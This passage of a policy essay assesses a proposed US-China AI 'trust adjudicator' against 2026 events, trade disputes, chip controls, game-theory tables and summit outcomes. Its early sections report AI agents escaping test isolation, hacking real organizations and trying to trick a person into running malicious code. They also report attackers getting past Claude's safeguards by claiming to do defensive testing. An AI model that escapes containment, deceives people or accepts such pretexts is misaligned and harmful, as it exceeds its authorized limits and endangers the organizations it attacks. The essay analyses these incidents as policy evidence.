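The evidence from 2026 is more worrying, because AI agents affected systems outside the laboratory. In July, Anthropic disclosed that Claude models had broken into three organizations during cybersecurity tests, a week after OpenAI disclosed similar incidents (ABC News, *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations*, 2026). Anthropic attributed its case to a failure of containment. By its account, OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown software flaw to escape isolation (Horne, *Anthropic found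 Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests*, 2026). In August, the AI Security Institute reported unauthorized actions by agents from both companies, including one that had tried to trick a person into running malicious code (Stanciuc, *UK testers catch OpenAI and Anthropic agents misbehaving in the lab*, 2026). CNA's *OpenAI, Anthropic AI agents implicated in new security breaches* (2026) identified the models as Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6-Sol.

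These incidents are much better evidence than the rescue test that AI agents can do unauthorized harm, but they are weaker evidence of scheming. A cybersecurity test asks a model to attack something, and a model that attacks the wrong target may be taking its assigned task too far. OpenAI's case comes closer to Friedman's claim, since its models got past a barrier, and trying to trick someone is deceptive whatever the cause. Mitchell might not be surprised, because in her 2025 column she expected the move toward autonomous agents to expose more misbehavior. She also agreed with researchers who oppose building fully autonomous agents.

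The case for the proposal depends on AI systems sometimes taking harmful actions that nobody authorized, and by late 2026 there was good evidence that they do. It doesn't depend on the systems having secret aims, and the proposal would work better if they had none, because a scheming system would look for ways around the adjudicator.

### Small attackers

Friedman calls it "certain" that AI without a trust architecture will empower criminals and terrorists, because "Bad guys are always early adopters!" This claim matters more to the proposal than any claim about AI's own motives, since it would give both governments a reason to cooperate even if AI only followed orders.

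One objection is that an attacker needs more than knowledge. Friedman's villain who poisons every seed in a region would also have to obtain the poison, spread it and avoid arrest. Software attacks are a better test of the claim, since an attacker can do nearly everything from a computer.

In 2024 Google's AI agent Big Sleep found a memory flaw in SQLite, a database program built into most phones and web browsers. Google reported the flaw to SQLite's developers in early October, and they fixed it the same day, before it reached an official release. Attackers have used AI too. In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a group had used its coding tool Claude Code against about 30 organizations and had broken into a few of them. Anthropic judged that the Chinese state sponsored the group and estimated that AI did 80% to 90% of the work.

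Defenders acted first in the SQLite case, which counts against Friedman's rule about early adopters, though it is only one case. Anthropic's disclosure shows that AI can do much of an attacker's work, but the attacker was a state-sponsored group, not the lone criminal Friedman has in mind. The example is also awkward for him because Anthropic named China as the sponsor, and he wants China and the United States to cooperate against such attacks.

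The July 2026 disclosures are stronger evidence for Friedman on this point. If AI agents can break into real organizations without anyone intending it, someone with little skill might direct similar agents to do it on purpose, unless safeguards or access controls prevent it. His word "certain" is still too strong, but the worry is reasonable.

Hacking is also a problem for the adjudicator, because a security auditor and an attacker may make identical requests for a model to find flaws in a program. The group that Anthropic caught had told Claude that it was doing defensive testing. An adjudicator that blocked all such requests would also have stopped Big Sleep, while one that allowed them would have to know who was asking or catch the attack later.

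### Trade in AI products

Friedman predicts that distrust will stop Americans and Chinese from buying each other's AI products. His prediction depends on distrust of companies and governments, so it would hold even if Mitchell were right about everything. Two products that were already in dispute when Friedman wrote allow a partial test of the prediction.

The first is TikTok. Courts blocked Trump's 2020 order banning the app, and Joe Biden revoked it in 2021. In 2024 Congress passed a law requiring ByteDance to sell the American business or face a ban, and the Supreme Court upheld it in January 2025. The app was unavailable in the US for less than a day. Trump then repeatedly postponed enforcement while the parties negotiated. In January 2026 a joint venture with mostly non-Chinese investors took charge of American users' data and was to retrain the recommendation algorithm on it. ByteDance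 kept just under 20% of the venture.

Control of TikTok in the United States changed because of distrust, but the service continued there. The change took more than five years and required a law and the consent of both governments. The two countries did not have to agree on ethics to reach the settlement. An adjudicator inside the app would not have resolved the main American complaint, which was about Chinese control over the data and the algorithm.

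Cars fit Friedman's prediction better. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department issued a rule banning the import and sale of connected passenger cars with certain communications or automated-driving software from companies under Chinese or Russian control, starting with the 2027 model year. A ban on communications hardware follows for the 2030 model year. Chinese-controlled carmakers may not sell connected cars in the United States, even if they build them there, unless the department grants an exception. The rule depends on who controls the supplier, so a company can't satisfy it just by showing that its code is harmless. This is close to the situation in the soybeans joke, though distrust was not the only cause. A 100% US tariff, imposed in 2024 to protect domestic industry, had already made Chinese electric cars hard to sell.

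China has treated Tesla less severely. From 2021, some Chinese authorities kept its cars away from military and government sites because of their cameras. Tesla stored its Chinese data in China, and some of the restrictions eased after a Chinese industry association found in 2024 that its cars met national data rules. Tesla kept selling cars in China under conditions that China set by itself.

Distrust has already restricted trade in some AI products, and Friedman was right to expect more of this. But his prediction that trade will shrink to soybeans and soy sauce assumes that governments will treat nearly every product as the United States treats Chinese cars. In 2025 Americans were still buying Chinese robot vacuum cleaners that map the inside of their homes. The proposal relies on the prediction mainly to give other countries a reason to accept its rules, since accepting them would bring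 access to a "zone of trusted A.I." That incentive is weaker if a company can get into a market by storing data locally, as Tesla did, or by selling a majority stake, as ByteDance did.

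## Racing, limited deals or a shared system

A government that distrusts its rival's AI can try to stay ahead, make limited agreements about the worst dangers, or build a shared system with the rival. In 2025 Friedman and Mundie called for a shared system. By May 2026 Friedman was asking for something closer to a limited agreement, the only kind Washington and Beijing have made.

### Staying ahead

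In July 2025 Trump declared that America had started the AI race and would win it, as Babic and Wong recount in *Countries must move beyond seeing AI as a race* (2026). Democrats have also argued for keeping the lead. Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon under Biden, wrote in Foreign Affairs in January 2025 that the United States was ahead for the moment and that Trump should build on Biden's work to stay there. People who hold this view fear that if China dominated AI, it would gain an irreversible military and economic advantage.

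People who care about AI safety can still want the United States to keep its lead. If Americans can't check whether China is holding back, they could hold back alone and end up permanently weaker. A country that is a year ahead can also spend some months testing a model without losing its lead, and its defenders can use the best models to repair software before attackers have anything comparable. On 20 November 2026, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that American labs had to keep their lead as the best defense against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers were already using, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). In the Financial Times' *China’s own Mythos is coming* (2026), a former National Security Council official wants Washington to block China's access to the most advanced technology.

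The main tool for this is control over chips, though the rules keep changing. In December 2025 Trump allowed Nvidia to sell China its H200 chip in return for a 25% fee, and critics including Senator Elizabeth Warren accused him of selling out national security. Eleven months later the H200 was still the best chip China could buy under license. Bessent said that Chinese companies had ordered few because they were trying to build their own, and he guessed that China was "probably many years behind". On 16 November 2026 the Commerce Department tightened the rules again and also restricted the use of advanced chips in overseas data centers, where Chinese companies can rent computing power without importing anything.

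Chip controls can slow a rival's progress, but they don't protect a hospital with unpatched software. Yang and Zhang, writing after Anthropic announced its Claude Mythos Preview model, warn Americans not to confuse being first with being safe, because models like it make the whole world more vulnerable. American companies also built the agents that broke into outside systems in 2026. The extra time a lead provides for testing helps only if the leader uses it to test, which is hard to do while promising to win a race.

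### Deals that need little trust

Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, thinks an agreement should not depend on trust. She doubts the two governments will soon agree on privacy, censorship, military use or the values that AI should serve. But neither would benefit from losing control of a system that can copy itself or help someone make a biological weapon.

Wagman would have the United States and China negotiate when to slow AI development instead of how fast it should go. They would first agree on warning signs, such as AI doing a rapidly growing share of AI research, models trying to manipulate their own tests, or an unusual jump in a developer's use of computing power. If the signs indicated that a dangerous capability was arriving faster than the safeguards, developers would slow or pause specified kinds of work before they reached it. Wagman accepts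 that perfect verification is impossible. She wants cheating to be detectable enough, and its consequences serious enough, that each side finds it worthwhile to comply.

Wagman used to head Israel's anti-money-laundering authority and chaired a risk group at the Financial Action Task Force, the intergovernmental body that assesses countries' financial controls and publicly lists those that fall short. Listing can badly hurt a small country because foreign banks become wary of its customers. It is less clear who could do the same to the United States or China. Several of her warning signs would also be visible only inside a company. She adopts Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei's idea of having independent evaluators work inside the labs, but notes that this alone would not tell Beijing what an American lab was doing.

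Other advocates of limited cooperation ask for less. In *Why the U.S. Must Simultaneously Compete—and Cooperate—With China on AI*, Raimondo (2026) wants to "outcompete China on the technology itself" while working with it on the risks. That sounds like Friedman's co-opetition, but Raimondo imposed Biden's chip controls as commerce secretary, so she clearly does not think cooperation requires selling China everything. In *How to Make the U.S.-China AI Race Less Dangerous*, Gewirtz and Sheehan (2026) think the two countries "aren't ready to slow down" but still have plenty to discuss. Warning a rival about an accident does not require either side to stop building anything, so such deals are easier to reach than Wagman's brakes, but they also restrain the two countries much less.

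### Building something together

Friedman and Mundie's adjudicator would go wherever an AI product went, while a deal between governments directly binds only those governments. The adjudicator could also reassure ordinary buyers, which a hotline between governments cannot do.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, propose sharing the technology itself. They think a race could cause a war before either country wins the race, because the one falling behind might attack while it still can. They also reject disarmament. Building fewer missiles frees money for hospitals, but giving up advanced AI also means giving up the medicines and wealth it might have produced.

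AI models, however, are easy to copy, so the leader could let its rival catch up simply by handing over a copy. But it might hand over an inferior model and keep a better one secret. Goldstein and Salib therefore want the two governments to merge a top lab from each country, perhaps OpenAI and DeepSeek, into an "OpenSeek" with the best researchers and the most computing power in the world. As long as the joint lab stayed at the frontier, neither country would need to fear a better model elsewhere. The lab would tune one base model into an American and a Chinese version, each suited to its country's politics and values. The two countries would also split the computing power for running the models roughly equally.

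Goldstein and Salib's plan avoids a problem with the trust adjudicator, because it doesn't require agreement on one moral code. But the two governments would still have to trust each other, since the lab would stay ahead only if both kept giving it their best people and chips, and either could run a secret project. The equal split of computing power would also require Washington to abandon its chip policy.

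### When holding back pays

Babic and Wong, two philosophers at the University of Hong Kong, deny that AI is a race and compare it instead to a stag hunt, in which hunters can catch a stag only together but each can catch a rabbit alone. In the tables below, each government must choose either to hold back on the most dangerous AI work or to race ahead with it. The first number in each cell is the value of the outcome to the United States, and the second is its value to China. The numbers are invented, but they illustrate what the two sides of the argument disagree about.

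| Stag hunt | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **US races** | 3, 0 | 3, 3 |

If Washington races, it gets a payoff of 3 whatever China does. If it holds back, it gets 4 when China does the same and 0 when China doesn't. If the probability that China holds back is *p*, holding back is worth 4*p* on average, which is more than 3 only if *p* is above 75%. A government that is 70% sure its rival will hold back should therefore still race, even though both would prefer to hold back together.

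People who want to stay ahead think the payoff for racing against a rival who has stopped is higher. If it is 5 instead of 3, the two sides are playing a different game.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| **US holds back** | 4, 4 | 0, 5 |
| **US races** | 5, 0 | 3, 3 |

Now racing is better for the United States if China holds back (5 against 4) and also if China races (3 against 0). Trust makes no difference, because Washington would do better to race even if it were certain that China would keep its word. China faces the same choice, so both race and get 3, when they could have had 4 by holding back.

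Babic and Wong argue for the stag hunt because one country's use of an AI model doesn't stop another from using it. But two countries can't both have military dominance, so the disagreement is mostly about whether a lead in AI would turn into lasting power over the other country. If it would, an agreement has to change the payoffs; otherwise, better communication might be enough.

Wagman's penalties would do that. For example, if inspectors caught half of all cheats and the penalty was 4, the average payoff from cheating on a restrained rival would fall from 5 to 3. That would restore the stag hunt, but each side would still need to be more than 75% confident that the other would hold back. Early detection could lower this threshold, because a country that discovers the cheating quickly can start racing again before it falls far behind. If this raised the value of holding back alone from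 0 to 2, the threshold would fall to 50%.

The tables treat the two countries as equals. An American who thinks the United States is well ahead will value racing more, and a Chinese official who sees Washington tightening its chip rules has less reason to expect American restraint.

### Whether China is more worried

Mundie has said that the Chinese often seem more worried about AI than Americans do, but this isn't true of the public. In a 2024 Ipsos survey, 83% of Chinese respondents said AI products had more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39% of Americans.

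He may have meant the officials and experts he meets, for whom there is better evidence. Xi told the Politburo in April 2025 that AI brings unprecedented risks. In November 2025 more than 30 participants from the two countries, including Kahl, met in Dubai for the 13th round of an unofficial security dialogue. They worked on ranking AI risks and on what each side means by "loss of control", according to *The 13th China–U.S. Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence* (2025) from CISS, a security studies center at Tsinghua University.

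Official statements are less anxious. When Beijing confirmed in May 2026 that the governments would hold talks on AI, the foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun spoke of promoting AI's development as well as improving its governance (Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026)). In November Xie Feng, the Chinese ambassador in Washington, called for making cooperation the main theme and handling differences carefully, according to *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), a Phoenix TV report on a dinner where Bessent also spoke. China Daily's editorial *中美在人工智能领域的对话与合作有利于管控风险* (2026) was blunter, accusing the United States of contradicting itself by promoting cooperation on AI while restricting high-tech exports to China.

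That complaint dates back to at least May 2024, when American and Chinese officials first held talks on AI, in Geneva. The Americans brought technical experts to discuss extreme risks, while the Chinese brought diplomats who wanted export controls lifted. Chinese officials plainly want to talk, but the reason could be worry about AI, a desire for chips, or both. An American negotiator would have to distinguish between these motives, which Mundie's remark doesn't do.

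### Friedman's narrower request

In September 2025 Friedman predicted that the United States and China would have to cooperate "at a depth our two countries have never attempted before". His requests became more specific after 7 April 2026, when Anthropic gave a limited group of organizations access to Mythos, a model unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Friedman (2026), in *Anthropic has released a new AI model, Claude Mythos Preview*, again relied on Mundie. Mundie wanted the United States, China and other responsible countries to build protected spaces within the main public and private networks, and to let trusted companies and governments move their critical services there. These spaces would protect an attacker's possible targets, whereas the adjudicator was meant to judge the attacker's AI.

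In his New York Times column published about a week before the Beijing summit in May, Friedman does not mention the adjudicator or use the word "trust". Mundie argues there that China and the United States already deter each other in cyberspace. If China turned off the lights in Washington, the United States could do the same in Beijing. But a small group with a laptop has no electricity grid to lose, so this threat doesn't deter it. He calls the danger a motive for the two countries to cooperate, "if only on this narrow issue".

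Friedman wanted the two governments to work with seven companies, which he calls the "I7": Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Alibaba, DeepSeek and ByteDance. This improves on the 2025 plan because he names who would have to act and identifies a danger that both governments can recognize without settling their moral differences. Mundie adds that the first step should be to control the distribution of these models and build defenses in case they leak. But the list leaves out other developers, such as xAI and Moonshot, and Friedman doesn't say what obligations the seven would have to one another. He also doesn't mention chip controls, although Chinese officials had been raising them for two years.

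He had narrowed his initial request but still believed a larger system would eventually be needed, since he ended by calling for coexistence "at a planetary scale".

### What the governments agreed

Before 2026 the two countries' leaders had agreed on little about AI. In November 2023 Biden and Xi agreed to government talks, which took place in Geneva the following May. In Peru in November 2024, they declared that humans should keep control of nuclear weapons. This declaration restrained governments in one extreme case and required no change to commercial AI.

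In Beijing in May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed that their governments would hold talks on AI, which promised to end a two-year gap in direct talks on AI safety, according to *China-US launch AI dialogue*, a newsletter on Chinese AI policy. Bessent said they would "set up a protocol" on best practices to keep advanced models away from nonstate actors, according to Brookings's *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* (2026). This is very close to what Mundie had just asked for, but there is no evidence that the column influenced either government. By Friedman's own account, AI was already likely to be on the summit's agenda, and Mythos had given both governments the same reason to act.

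The summit also achieved little on AI. CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition* concludes from Trump's remarks on the flight home that the leaders discussed little about AI beyond shared safety standards. Trump's trade representative said they had not discussed chip controls, although Nvidia's chief executive had joined the trip.

On the Sunday before the September 2026 summit in Washington, Bessent and the Chinese vice premier He Lifeng led a discussion of AI during trade talks in New York. The Chinese state broadcaster CCTV called it the two sides' first dialogue on AI. The Hong Kong Economic Journal reported in *貝桑指中美兩個月後在深圳再就AI安全會談* that Bessent wanted a shared understanding of the main risks, including runaway agents and nonstate actors. The two countries' leaders then approved a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting AI incidents.

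The two governments announced the talks under different names. The White House called them a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government an "AI Dialogue", as the two statements in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) show. "Super intelligence" is Trump's preferred name for AI and does not mean that the talks are confined to machines more capable than humans. More seriously, neither government has said what counts as an incident, as Berkowitz pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). Without a definition, either government can decide that an embarrassing accident of its own does not count.

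The channel meets part of Friedman's May request, since a quick warning could help the other country defend itself. It does not control who gets the models, and the seven companies have no announced role in it. The dialogue also began inside the trade negotiations, where officials can bargain over AI safety along with tariffs, although Friedman had wanted separate technical, legal and diplomatic groups.

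**Shenzhen, November 2026.** In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said he expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (ChinaTechNews, *US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). A week later, the two governments had still not announced a date for the dialogue's November session or said who would staff the incident channel (EconoTimes, *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear*, 2026). Trump and Xi discussed AI when they met on 19 November. Neither government appears to have published an account of a separate session, so the New York talks remain the dialogue's only meeting on record.

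After the summit, Trump told NBC that he and Xi thought it was good to have "at least minimum guardrails" but "didn't get into the definition", according to the news aggregator BigGo Finance in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). The same day, he said he opposed strong regulation of AI and would not allow it.

Bessent was more definite about what they had agreed on weapons, but he described it in two ways. He told CNBC that humans should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and also that no "major military operation" should begin without a human. A drone that picks its own target would break the first rule but perhaps not the second. Even the weaker version goes further than the agreement in Peru, because it covers conventional weapons. It also runs against Mundie's principle that only AI can regulate AI, because the two governments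 chose, as in Peru, to rely on people for the most dangerous decisions.

The announced terms don't include a referee inside AI products, a shared moral code or conditions that other countries must accept before they can trade. The new chip rules came three days before the Shenzhen meeting, so the United States was still trying to stay ahead while it made limited deals. Raimondo might call that consistent, but China Daily had called the same combination a contradiction four days before the rules came out.

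Trump and Xi are due to hold their fourth meeting of 2026 at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December. AsiaOne expects them to discuss tariff cuts on about $30 billion of imports from each country and the future of their trade truce. The G20 would be an obvious place to bring other countries into an AI agreement, as Friedman wanted. But Patrick (2026) reports in *G20 summit in Miami perfect ‘backdrop for Trump-Xi meeting’* that American officials had already cut back the summit's agenda by July and were treating it as a backdrop for the meeting with Xi.
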